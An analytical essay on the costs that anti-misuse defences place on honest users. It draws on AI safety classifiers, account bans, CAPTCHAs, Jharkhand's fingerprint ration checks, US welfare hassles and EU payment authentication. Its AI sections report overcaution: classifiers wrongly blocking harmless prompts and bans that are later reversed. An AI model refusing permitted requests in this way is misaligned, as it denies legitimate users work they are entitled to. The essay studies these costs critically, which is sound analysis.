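# Who bears the cost when defences against AI misuse burden legitimate users

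## How a defence against misuse puts costs on honest people

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to do deliberate harm, for example to run a fraud, break into a computer network or work towards a biological weapon. The companies that run AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, defend against it by filtering requests, checking users' identities, closing accounts, withholding whole models, and putting watermarks (hidden statistical patterns) into AI output so that others can recognise it. Nearly everyone these defences affect is a legitimate user, meaning someone whose purpose is lawful and permitted, whether or not the defence recognises it. Legitimate users therefore bear some of the burden of stopping the rest. Banks, website operators and welfare offices were weighing fraud prevention against inconvenience long before chatbots existed, and much of the useful theory comes from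 those fields.

### The kinds of cost

A false positive is a legitimate person or request that a defence treats as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious one that it lets through. Many AI companies rely on safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they score as risky. These classifiers produce false positives in recognisable ways. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents one such classifier and reports that it sometimes flagged people who were asking about family gatherings or romantic interest, because it did not distinguish mentioning a sensitive subject from endorsing harm. The paper also disputes some of the errors because the benchmark had labelled as safe some requests that arguably deserved a flag, so any published false positive rate depends in part on who did the labelling.

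Better classifiers would not remove all of these mistakes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a virus evade immunity could type the same words. The content of such a dual-use request does not alone reveal its purpose. The developer can only choose a threshold, and a stricter one misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more legitimate ones. The extra blocks may affect some users more than others. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, notes that early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring online comments, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Muslim" or "gay".

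A defence also burdens the people it lets through. This friction is the time, effort, money or privacy it takes from them, and it tends to be tiny for each person but large in total. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, estimated the burden of computer security advice. One hour a year from each of 180 million internet users, valued at twice the US minimum wage, comes to about $2.6 billion. In a second example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. A precaution that takes every user more than about one second a day then wastes more time than the attack does. This second calculation counts only time, so it is of little use for judging defences against attacks that kill people.

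Loss of privacy is the hardest part of friction to price. Wybitul estimates that commercial identity checks cost under $2 per user, but they also let the provider link users' names to what they asked. This creates a risk of surveillance, and of exposure if the records leak.

Even users who never have to pass a check may get a worse product. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that a language model barred from producing any text about violence cannot help anyone write or analyse fiction that contains it. Users may also pay higher prices to cover the cost of the classifiers, the document checks and the staff who read appeals.

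Some people give up before they can be refused. A rule that requires a professional certificate shuts out researchers in countries that do not issue one, as Wybitul concedes. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, give a rough measure of how often people give up. In a side study reported in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), 174 of the 574 people who started, or 30%, left before finishing. They were crowd workers who were paid a small fee and had little at stake, so the rate could be very different among people who badly want access. Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand, India, provide field evidence on who drops out when the stakes are higher.

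### Who is charged and who pays

Economists use the word incidence for who finally bears a cost, as opposed to who is first charged. When a shop hires a guard against shoplifters, the wages first come out of the shop's account. If customers have no other convenient shop, the owner can add the wages to prices, and honest shoppers pay for the guard. If a rival across the street has no guard and lower prices, the owner has to take the loss or pay the staff less. The cost tends to fall on whoever can least easily go elsewhere. Shoppers also lose time to bag searches, but they bear that loss directly and can't pass it on to anyone.

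Online banking had much the same split when Herley studied it. Banks refunded almost all stolen money, and US rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for a loss reported within two days. Customers who followed all the security advice were therefore mostly working to protect the bank's money, and Herley thought it was rational for them to ignore the advice.

A defence against AI misuse can also help or harm third parties, who neither run the defence nor use the system it guards. A filter on pathogen questions mostly benefits members of the public, many of whom have never used the chatbot, while its costs fall first on biologists who use it every day.

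### When almost everyone is honest

The number of honest people a defence stops depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people or requests that are malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI service receives one million requests, of which ten are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

On average, the defence catches 9.5 of the ten malicious requests. It also blocks 1% of the 999,990 honest requests, or about 10,000. A flagged request therefore has roughly a one in 1,050 chance of being malicious. The table varies one number at a time.

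| Case | Malicious requests caught | Honest requests blocked | Honest blocks per malicious request caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting figures | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,053 |
| False positive rate falls tenfold, to 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 105 |
| Base rate rises tenfold, to 100 in a million | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Base rate rises to 1%, or 10,000 in a million | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1.04 |

A tenfold cut in false positives and a tenfold rise in the base rate improve the ratio equally, but only the cut in false positives reduces the number of honest people refused. With the higher base rate, the filter catches more malicious requests but still denies answers to about 10,000 honest people. Catching every malicious request instead of 95% would barely matter, because it would stop only half a request more per million.

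Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula, in a study of the tools US courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial. Write π for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (here 95% / 1% = 95). Then

share of flags that are correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

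If 1% of people are dangerous, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 before half its flags are right, meaning it must be 99 times as likely to flag a dangerous person as a harmless one. If ten in a million are dangerous, it needs a ratio of about 100,000. Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores does not change the ratio. Only better information about who is dangerous can raise it.

Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. The false alarm rate had to fall to around one in 100,000 records for most alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop responding to them,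 so false positives can also weaken the defence.

In published tests, filters for AI systems wrongly flag far more than one in 100,000 harmless prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports average false positive rates of 1.1% to 1.4% for its classifier, depending on the underlying language model. The classifier flagged none of the coding or school mathematics prompts, but it flagged between 3% and 6% of prompts in a set of general instructions. Wybitul cites a rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a filter from the AI company Anthropic.

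Such filters can still be worth using. A thousand wrongful blocks may be justified if they stop one mass killing, but absurd if they only stop one rude poem, and a break-even formula can quantify that judgement. A wrongful block may also do little harm if the person can rephrase and carry on, though if rephrasing is that easy, an attacker can do it too.

### Ordeals: when a hoop sorts people and when it fails

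Filters are meant to identify malicious users. Another approach is to impose a burden on everyone and let people sort themselves by whether they accept it. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, used the term "ordeals" for burdens that are pure waste but that people must accept to qualify for a benefit. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in healthcare.

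In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, two people are eligible for a welfare payment. One would gain 100 units of wellbeing from it and the other only 10. If an application requirement reduces each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, the second person won't apply, while the first will and still gain 89. Nobody receives the 11 units the first person loses, but the programme's money now goes where it does the most good.

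The two people in this example find the hoop equally unpleasant, and it works because the intended recipient wants the benefit more. Misuse often reverses that. A student with a passing question may value the answer slightly, while someone months into planning an attack may value it a great deal, so a hoop that is equally unpleasant for both deters the student first. The defence then has to burden the attacker more than the honest user. Nichols and Zeckhauser likewise require that a restriction burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients. This approach fails when determined attackers find the hoop easier than honest people do. Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, derives a formal version of this result for taxes and transfers, where an ordeal cannot help if the higher-ability people it should screen out can complete it more easily. Even when an ordeal is harder for the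 people it should screen out, it has to improve the sorting enough to make up for the effort it wastes.

A proposed defence against email spam would have hindered many honest senders. In 1992 the computer scientists Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle for every message, which would barely affect a person writing to friends but make spamming impractical. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be, given that spammers can hijack other people's computers. If spammers had a million hijacked machines, holding spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, or nearly six minutes of computing per message. The average machine sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, but people send in bursts. Using hourly records from a large British internet provider,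 Laurie and Clayton found that the limit would have hindered 13% of honest senders.

Some CAPTCHAs are also now harder for people than for the bots they are meant to block. Searles and colleagues (2023) compared their participants' results with published bot attacks. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were 50% to 84% accurate, while bots took under a second and were 99.8% accurate. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) regards the older designs as obsolete because AI systems can now solve them, and notes that more complicated tasks are harder for people too. Solving times in the 2023 study rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) warns that the burden may fall disproportionately on people with disabilities.

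Employers may keep asking for application materials that no longer help them choose between applicants. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models an employer who asks for cover letters and similar material when AI lets some applicants polish theirs with almost no effort. As that ability spreads unevenly, the letters reveal less about who would do the job well, and in the limit the employer does best to hire on credentials and work history alone. But applicants do the work of writing the letters, so the employer has no reason of its own to stop asking for them. In the model, the effort applicants waste can approach the entire value of the job to them. The result assumes that, among applicants with equal credentials, skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, and the evidence cited in the paper does not settle whether this is true.

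### Why wrongful blocks are easy to overlook

A successful attack usually has a victim who complains. When a fraudster uses a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the charge, the merchant pays a fee and the loss appears in the accounts. SEON's *The Revenue You're Losing Before the Chargeback Arrives* contrasts this with an honest customer whose card the system declines, who sees a generic message, leaves and usually doesn't ask why. SEON sells fraud-prevention software and has an interest in exaggerating the problem, but the mechanism is plausible without its figures. The mechanism also affects how rules change. SEON's *False Declines* observes that they gradually get stricter because nobody is blamed for tightening them.

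Appeals reveal some wrongful bans. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and about 11% of appeals succeeded, so the company reversed 0.4% of all bans. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were around 1.2 million wrongful bans. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since spammers have little reason to appeal, but the published figures don't show by how much. In the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The rise to 11% could mean more wrongful bans or a fairer review.

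Research can also miss people who give up. Searles and colleagues did not record how many participants abandoned their main study, and they caution that its solving times describe only users who are willing to solve CAPTCHAs.

SEON's remedy is to contact a sample of declined customers and count how many were genuine. A shop can do this because it has their names and orders. An AI company would have much more difficulty finding a researcher who read the list of required documents and closed the page without applying.

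## Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand, India

Ration shops in the Indian state of Jharkhand began checking fingerprints to prevent fraud. The state has a list of households that qualify for subsidised food, so economists could find and survey people the checks had turned away as well as those who got their grain. The checks were introduced in different areas at different times, in random order, which makes it possible to separate their effects from other changes.

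### How grain goes missing

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people. Every month the government ships grain to local ration shops, where dealers hand it out to households with ration cards, at a standard 5 kg per person in Jharkhand. Leakage is the grain that leaves the government's stores but never reaches a household. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, economists who have surveyed the system, report that leakage in Jharkhand was 80% to 85% from 2001 to 2008 and had fallen to around 20% by early 2017. They credit reforms such as computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements, which reduced theft without shutting anyone out.

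A dealer can steal in two main ways. In identity fraud, the dealer claims grain in the name of a household that does not exist or never came. In quantity fraud, the dealer might give a real customer 20 kg but record 25. Fingerprint checks can expose identity fraud but not quantity fraud, because the customer is there to give a fingerprint. Fake households were also rare by 2017, accounting for at most 3% of ration cards.

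### Two reforms, one after the other

The first reform put a fingerprint scanner in each ration shop. Households had to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, India's 12-digit identity number, which the government ties to each holder's fingerprints and iris scans. Someone from the household then had to give a fingerprint each time it collected food.

Under the second reform, known as reconciliation, the government used the scanners' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Until then, it had sent every shop a full month's supply for all its cards, whatever the shop had left over. Now, if a shop received 75 quintals (a quintal is 100 kg) and recorded handing out only 60, the government would send it 15 fewer the next month. A dealer who kept a household's grain would lose the same amount from the next delivery.

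Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied both reforms in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. With the state government, they randomised the order in which 132 sub-districts got the scanners, and 87 got them about nine months before the other 45. They followed 3,840 beneficiaries, chosen to represent a population of 15.1 million, and compared what households received with what the government shipped to their shops. Reconciliation started everywhere at once, in July 2017, so they had to evaluate it with a before-and-after comparison.

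The fingerprint check alone did not change average leakage. The government still shipped a full supply to every shop, so a dealer who turned someone away could keep that person's share. The cost of collecting rations rose by 17%, mainly because people made more wasted trips, presumably after the scanner failed to recognise them. Nearly 300,000 people lost their rations. Most belonged to households that had not linked their ration cards to an Aadhaar number when the reform began. These households tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest, and their incomplete paperwork had little to do with whether anyone was cheating.

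Officials also cancelled about 6% of ration cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018, and the state government listed the removal of "fake" cards among its achievements. No more than 3% of cards were fake, so at least half of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Drèze and colleagues say that officials did not warn the cardholders or tell them why. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

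Reconciliation did more damage. According to shop records, by the end of June 2017 the average shop in the areas that got scanners first should have had more than 77 quintals of undistributed grain, roughly a full month's supply. The government treated this grain as if it were still in the shops and cut deliveries to match, by about 38% on average in those areas. Many dealers had already disposed of the grain, and some told their customers that none had come. In the first month, another 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing. Dealers and households complained, officials granted exemptions, and the state suspended the policy within four months.

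Leakage is the grain the government shipped minus the grain households received, so every kilogram the government held back came out of either what dealers took or what households ate. In the first month, 66% of the cut came out of leakage and 34% out of rations. Over all four months, the split was 51% to 49%, although the state had meant to recover the missing grain from dealers. Counting both reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

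### The dispute over what was gained

Drèze and colleagues had already surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that fingerprint checks had caused "pain without gain". In September 2020 they welcomed the larger study's confirmation of that result but objected to how the researchers had presented its other findings. Articles for the general public had reported that leakage fell but did not make clear that this finding came from outside the randomised trial, and at least one did not mention that the policy behind the fall collapsed within four months. Drèze and colleagues also thought the fall was less a lasting reduction in theft than a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had previously kept. They read the study's estimates as showing that, in the fourth month, leakage was above its earlier trend and households were still getting less food.

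Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied the next month in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. They accepted that they should have distinguished the randomised evidence from the rest, but defended the finding. Shipments and leakage had dropped abruptly when reconciliation began. There was no such drop for sugar, salt and kerosene, which the same shops sold but the government did not reconcile. The drop in grain was also larger where scanners had been in use for longer, as one would expect if the accumulated records were causing it. Even before the second reform started, dealers in those areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall. Their estimates were 72% lower than those of dealers elsewhere, which suggests that they expected to have less grain to steal.

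This is good evidence that reconciliation reduced leakage for a few weeks. It does not show whether a permanent policy would have done so, which was the main question for Drèze and colleagues. The dealers' expectations do not answer that question, because the dealers formed them before they saw how quickly the government would back down. The state brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the study had ended.

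Muralidharan and colleagues tried to estimate what the new rule would have achieved if it had been better run. Households could have suffered because the government charged shops for up to 11 months of missing stock all at once, which would be a temporary shock. But the rule might also have permanently weakened customers' bargaining position, because a dealer could now make them sign for grain they had not received by warning that otherwise there would be none next month. To separate these effects, the researchers used the random order of the rollout, which had left some shops with much larger stocks on paper than others. They estimated that if every shop had started from zero, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, and households would not have suffered significant harm.

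Drèze and colleagues called this estimate very speculative. Muralidharan and colleagues answered that random assignment is a textbook basis for such a calculation, provided that when an area got scanners affected later results only through the size of the paper stocks. That condition might not hold, because dealers and customers in the early areas also had nine more months to get used to the machines, link their cards or find ways round the check. The estimate is a reason to test starting from zero, but imposing that policy on millions of people without a trial would be risky.

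The exchange ended in November 2020 with *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, 2020), which discussed who would act on advice about fingerprint checks. Someone advising the government might recommend more checks on condition that officials pay attention to beneficiaries' experience, but someone advising the beneficiaries would have to ask how likely officials were to do that. Drèze and colleagues thought it very unlikely in Jharkhand.

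### Why a similar check worked in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and colleagues had some reason for optimism, because they had earlier studied a biometric check that helped the people who had to pass it. The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced cards with fingerprint authentication for two cash programmes, one guaranteeing paid work to rural households and the other providing pensions to elderly, widowed and disabled people. J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India* summarises a randomised rollout that reached 19 million people. After two years the new system handled only about half of all payments, but leakage had fallen by 41% in the work scheme and 47% in the pensions. Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, and the money arrived six to ten days sooner. Nobody seems to have lost access, and about nine in ten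 beneficiaries preferred the new system. The time workers saved was worth an estimated $4.5 million a year, slightly more than the $4 million it cost to run the cards for the work scheme.

The two states' results look very different when set out in the same terms.

| Reform | What the government paid out | What beneficiaries received | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jharkhand, fingerprints alone | Unchanged | Little change on average, but nearly 300,000 people lost their rations | Unchanged |
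| Jharkhand, deliveries cut to match records | Fell | Fell by about half as much | Fell, but only briefly |
| Andhra Pradesh, fingerprint cards | Unchanged | Rose | Fell by 41% and 47% |

In Andhra Pradesh, all the recovered money went to beneficiaries. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference to the governments' aims. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, so it put payment staff in the villages, did not make the card compulsory, and allowed generous manual overrides so that staff could pay people who could not authenticate. Jharkhand aimed mainly to save money, and in practice its shops had no such override.

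Dealers in Jharkhand had sometimes made informal exceptions. Drèze and colleagues describe an imaginary widow whose worn fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Before reconciliation, the dealer might have given her rice anyway, since the government would replace it. Reconciliation was meant to stop dealers from stealing, but it also penalised those who helped people like her, because any rice given out without a fingerprint now came out of the dealer's own supply.

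A comparison between the two states can't prove that the override made the difference. Andhra Pradesh was delivering cash and Jharkhand grain, and Andhra Pradesh also paid banks a 2% commission on the money they delivered, which gave them a reason to make the system work. Drèze and colleagues put more weight on the technology and prefer smartcards to Jharkhand's online checks, but Muralidharan and colleagues found no sign that the check did more harm where the data connection was worse. The main argument for the override is that most households excluded by Jharkhand's first reform had unlinked cards, and a clerk with the power to make exceptions could have served them on the spot. Andhra Pradesh also shows that leakage can fall substantially even with such exceptions in place. In a later review of more than a decade of such reforms, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards against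 exclusion first among their policy suggestions, including a fallback that works offline.

### Who gives up when applying gets harder

The people who lost out in Jharkhand were already on the ration list. Many other checks require people to apply, and the theory of ordeals predicts that a hassle can improve the mix of applicants if it deters those who need the benefit least. Two American studies tested this prediction and reached opposite conclusions.

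Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 closures of local Social Security offices. These offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether applicants qualify medically, so a closure makes applying harder without changing who qualifies. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications fell by 10%, and the number of people who ended up receiving benefits fell by 16%.

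Those two figures are enough to show that the hassle sorted people badly. If Δ_A is the proportional change in applications and Δ_R the change in recipients, the share of applicants who succeed changes by a factor of

(1 + Δ_R) / (1 + Δ_A) = 0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93.

The success rate fell by about 7%, whereas it would have risen if the closures had mainly discouraged people with weak claims. The closures discouraged around 34 people who would have qualified for every ten whose claims would have failed.

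The losses were concentrated in the middle of the range of need.

| Group | Fall in applications |
| --- | --- |
| Would have been rejected | 5% |
| Moderately severe condition, accepted only on appeal | 34% |
| Severe condition, accepted at once | 17% |
| Very severe condition, improvement not expected | 3% |
| Did not finish high school | 14% |
| College graduates | 5% |

The extra burden was fairly small. Average waits at the remaining offices rose by less than five minutes, and the drive to the nearest one by about ten. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, 4% to the longer drive, and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. Lost time alone would explain the drop only if applicants valued an hour at about $100, and many had earned less than $5,000 a year. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times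 what they saved. That ratio depends on accepting the government's own standard for who deserves benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions count as deserving, the closures are a net gain.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, tested the opposite change, making it easier to apply. They studied about 30,000 people aged 60 and over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but were not receiving them. A third got no letter or help, a third got a letter saying they were likely to be eligible, and a third got the letter plus help over the phone with the application. Within nine months, 6% of the first group, 11% of the second and 18% of the third had enrolled.

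People who enrolled after a letter or phone call were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. Average monthly benefits, which are higher for people with lower incomes, were $146 in the group left alone, $115 in the letter group and $101 in the group that also got help. The extra enrolees also tended to have fewer chronic illnesses. So the hassle of applying had been screening out better-off people, much as the theory predicts. But about 70% of those who got a letter never phoned, and they looked needier than those who did. The results also suggest that people underestimated how much they would gain, especially the neediest.

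The two studies dealt with different obstacles. An office closure took help away from people who might have been about to apply, whereas a letter could only affect people who opened it and acted on it. A designer can't know whether an obstacle will select the right people without checking who drops out.

### Applying this to checks on AI users

Companies that restrict powerful AI systems to users who prove their identity face some of the same problems. A passport check can stop one person from opening fifty accounts under invented names, but not from misusing an account in their own name, just as a fingerprint check could not stop a dealer from giving people less food than they were owed. Before a company asks everyone for documents, it should know how much of the misuse it sees depends on false identities. If very little does, just as very little ration fraud depended on fake cards by 2017,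 most of the people it refuses will probably be honest users with incomplete paperwork.

A company could also use the study's method when adding a check for existing customers, by introducing it in random order and surveying customers with and without the check, including those who stopped using the product. For a programme that takes applications, it could compare the falls in applications and approvals, as Deshpande and Li did. If a new document requirement reduces applications by 10% and approvals by 16%, it is driving away qualified people at a higher rate than unqualified ones. This only works if reviewers keep to the same standard and are usually right, which is easier to assume when they judge a disability claim than when they judge a stranger's intentions.

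Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's result about underestimated benefits likely has a parallel among AI users. A biologist who has never used an unrestricted model may not know what it could do for her, so she may not think the forms are worth filling in. The welfare studies can't show whether this happens with AI users, but if it does, it is another reason why access requirements may deter honest people before they deter determined attackers.

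Manual override is harder to copy for AI uses where a mistake could do great harm. When a ration shop makes an exception for the wrong household of five, the public loses 25 kg of grain that month, so clerks can be generous. Reviewers can be similarly generous with many everyday AI restrictions, such as a limit meant to stop spam. But one mistaken exception for help with a dangerous pathogen could kill many people, so an override has to involve a real review by someone who can examine the person's work. That is slower and more expensive, and appeals in AI access programmes have the same problem.

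Being refused by an AI model also usually does less harm than losing a ration card. A family in Jharkhand that lost its card could not get the same subsidised grain elsewhere. Many AI users can switch to another company's model, although attackers can too.

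## Extra authentication for online card payments in Europe

Since September 2019, EU law has required people who pay electronically to prove their identity in two different ways. This requirement, called strong customer authentication, comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Like the fingerprint check in Jharkhand, it burdens every customer to stop a few thieves. But it has many exemptions for low-risk payments, and a provider that uses one takes on the liability if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.

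Regulators publish detailed figures on payment fraud. Figures on the burden the check places on honest shoppers are less complete, and many come from companies that sell ways to reduce it.

### What happens at checkout

When a shopper enters card details, the shop's payment company sends them to the bank that issued the card, usually through 3D Secure. Unless an exemption applies, the bank asks for at least two of the three kinds of proof defined in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023): something the shopper knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Opening a banking app with a fingerprint can supply two of these. The approval works only for that amount and that payee, so a thief who intercepts an approval code can't use it to pay anyone else. A shopper who fails or abandons the check has to start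 again, pay another way or go without the purchase.

Many online shops were not ready in September 2019. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the technical standards, let national regulators delay enforcing the rule for online card payments until the end of 2020. The UK, which had left the EU but kept the rule, finished introducing it in March 2022.

### How much fraud the check prevents

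In the Bank of Italy study *The security of retail payment instruments*, Cologgi (2023) estimated that authentication reduces the risk of fraud by about 60% for remote card payments (those made online or otherwise at a distance). That figure covers payments within Italy and from Italy to the rest of the EEA. For electronic money, such as prepaid cards, the estimate was about 80%. For payments to recipients outside the EEA, the estimated reduction was around half for both.

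The study used half-yearly reports from 554 Italian payment providers between late 2019 and the end of 2021. For each type of payment, Cologgi estimated

log(fraud) = a + x · log(payments) + provider effect + period effect + error,

once for authenticated payments and once for unauthenticated ones. The provider and period effects remove fixed differences between providers and changes that affected all of them at once. The number x is an elasticity, the percentage by which fraud rises when payments of that kind rise by 1%. For domestic card payments it was 0.127 with authentication and 0.305 without, and the first number is 58% lower than the second.

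This is weaker evidence than it looks, because authenticated payments made up only 27% of the value of remote payments over the period. A 1% increase in them was therefore a little over a third as much money as a 1% increase in unauthenticated payments. Even if the two kinds had been equally prone to fraud, the elasticity for authenticated payments would have been about 63% lower. The 60% figure could largely reflect this difference in size.

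Between late 2019 and late 2021, the authenticated share of Italian remote payments rose from 11% to 47%, while the fraud rate fell by 52% for remote card payments and by 30% for electronic money. EBA (2021) also reported a significant fall in online card fraud as providers across the EU adopted extra authentication. The pandemic was changing how people shopped in those years, so authentication may not explain the whole fall. Cologgi calculated that Italy saved about €25 million a year, assuming fraud rates would otherwise have stayed at their 2019 level.

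The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives more recent figures. In 2024, unauthenticated card payments within the EEA were twice as likely to be fraudulent as authenticated ones. Card fraud rates were also 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where authentication is often not compulsory, than when the payment was domestic. But fraudsters have other reasons to prefer foreign payments, including poor cooperation between banks in different countries. Comparing authenticated with unauthenticated payments can also mislead, because banks choose which ones to check. Authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, probably because the exemptions cover very safe transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

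The value of fraudulent payments across the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Recorded losses in 2024 were about €3.8 billion. Most of the increase in fraudulent payments came from bank transfers, where fraud rose by 24%, compared with 4% for cards. Fraudsters often trick customers into sending the money themselves, for example by phoning them and pretending to be from the bank. This accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Authentication does little to stop it, because the genuine customer passes the check.

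### Failed payments and a €57 billion forecast

Authentication often fails. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic-money companies, cites card-network data from the first half of 2021 in which about 22% of card payments in web browsers and 53% of those in apps failed to complete the bank's extra step. Cologgi mentions an Italian bank that found 22% of online purchases were left unfinished because of problems with the check. In an article published by Ochiana (2023), the fraud-prevention company Forter reported that when UK shops used 3D Secure for authentication, shoppers completed 79% of the payments, abandoned 8% and entered wrong details in 11%. The remaining 2% had technical faults. The success rate was 81% on the web and 72% on mobile phones.

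Nearly all of these failures must have involved honest people. About 0.07% of remote card payments in the EEA are fraudulent. Even if attempted fraud were ten times as common, thieves would make only seven in every 1,000 payment attempts. In Forter's data, about 210 in every 1,000 attempts failed.

A shopper whose payment fails can try again or use another card, so a failed attempt is not necessarily a lost sale. This matters when judging the industry's forecasts. In 2019, the payments company Stripe published a prediction by 451 Research that Europe would lose €57 billion of economic activity in the first year of the rule. The prediction drew on surveys of 500 payment professionals and 1,000 consumers in five countries. Finextra's *New Strong Customer Authentication rules could cost Europe EUR57bn* reproduces Stripe's announcement, which also promotes Stripe's products for dealing with the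 rule. CMSPI, a payments consultancy, later estimated that €108 billion of online sales were at risk in 2021, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *The economic impact of SCA on e-commerce in Europe*.

Regulators delayed enforcement, so the year covered by 451 Research's forecast did not go as planned. Later figures suggest that the check caused trouble, but they count failed attempts, so they can't be used to test a forecast of lost economic activity. They are also lower than some early warnings. CMSPI's tests had found that 35% of authenticated payments failed, according to The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*, while Forter's later figure for the UK was 21%. Online shopping in Italy grew by more than half in three years despite the check, though it might have grown faster without it.

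One example in Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) hints at a much smaller effect. A clothing retailer raised its exemption rate from 2.5% to 93%, and completed payments rose by only 1.7%. If the exemption rate covers all the retailer's payments, very few of its customers had been giving up for good because of authentication. But Forter, a vendor, chose this single retailer, which may already have been unusually good at handling authentication.

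Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to society. If a shopper abandons a €50 purchase, the shopper keeps the €50 and the shop keeps the goods. Society loses only what the two would have gained from the trade. Some lost sales also go to competitors. In 451 Research's survey, 52% of shoppers who abandoned a purchase finished it with one.

Small shops may well be the ones losing customers this way. Three in five businesses with fewer than 100 employees did not know about the rule, did not plan to comply by the deadline or could not say when they would be ready. Among retailers with more than 5,000 employees, only one in 25 payment professionals did not know about it. A large retailer can spread the cost of software and specialist staff over millions of sales. The total cost of compliance is uncertain because the European Commission found little evidence on the directive's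 overall costs and benefits, and what businesses told it mostly concerned the early period.

Consumers and companies also told the Commission that checks relying on smartphones had shut some groups of people out of online payments and online banking. The Commission does not say how many people were affected. Someone who can't use their bank's app may stop trying to shop online, and then they don't appear among the failed payments. The evidence on CAPTCHAs and welfare applications also misses people who give up.

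### Skipping the check when the risk looks low

The exemptions reduce this burden. Banks can let purchases under €30 through without authentication, but have to ask for it after five of them or once they add up to €100. Customers can put a payee on a trusted list, and for a subscription they only need to authenticate the first payment. Contactless payments in shops have an exemption too, which is the main reason customers authenticated only 40% of electronic card payments by number in 2024, but 64% by value.

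The most flexible exemption is transaction risk analysis. A provider with a low enough fraud rate may skip the check on remote payments of up to €500 that it judges low-risk, for example because the shopper is behaving normally and is in their usual location. Providers used this exemption for about 29% of unauthenticated remote card payments in 2024.

According to the EBA and ECB, most kinds of exempt remote card payment have a higher fraud rate than card payments overall, but the overall rate, 0.033% of value in 2024, includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The rate was 0.091% for all remote card payments and between 0.08% and 0.09% for those exempted by risk analysis. Providers therefore seem able to pick out payments that, even without extra authentication, are no riskier than the average remote card payment. Extra authentication might still have reduced fraud on these payments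 further.

Businesses can also misuse the exceptions. Payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a variable monthly bill, fall outside the rule. Some national authorities and trade bodies told the Commission that there was strong evidence that merchants were using this category to avoid authentication. The fraud rate for these payments in 2024 was between 0.12% and 0.15%.

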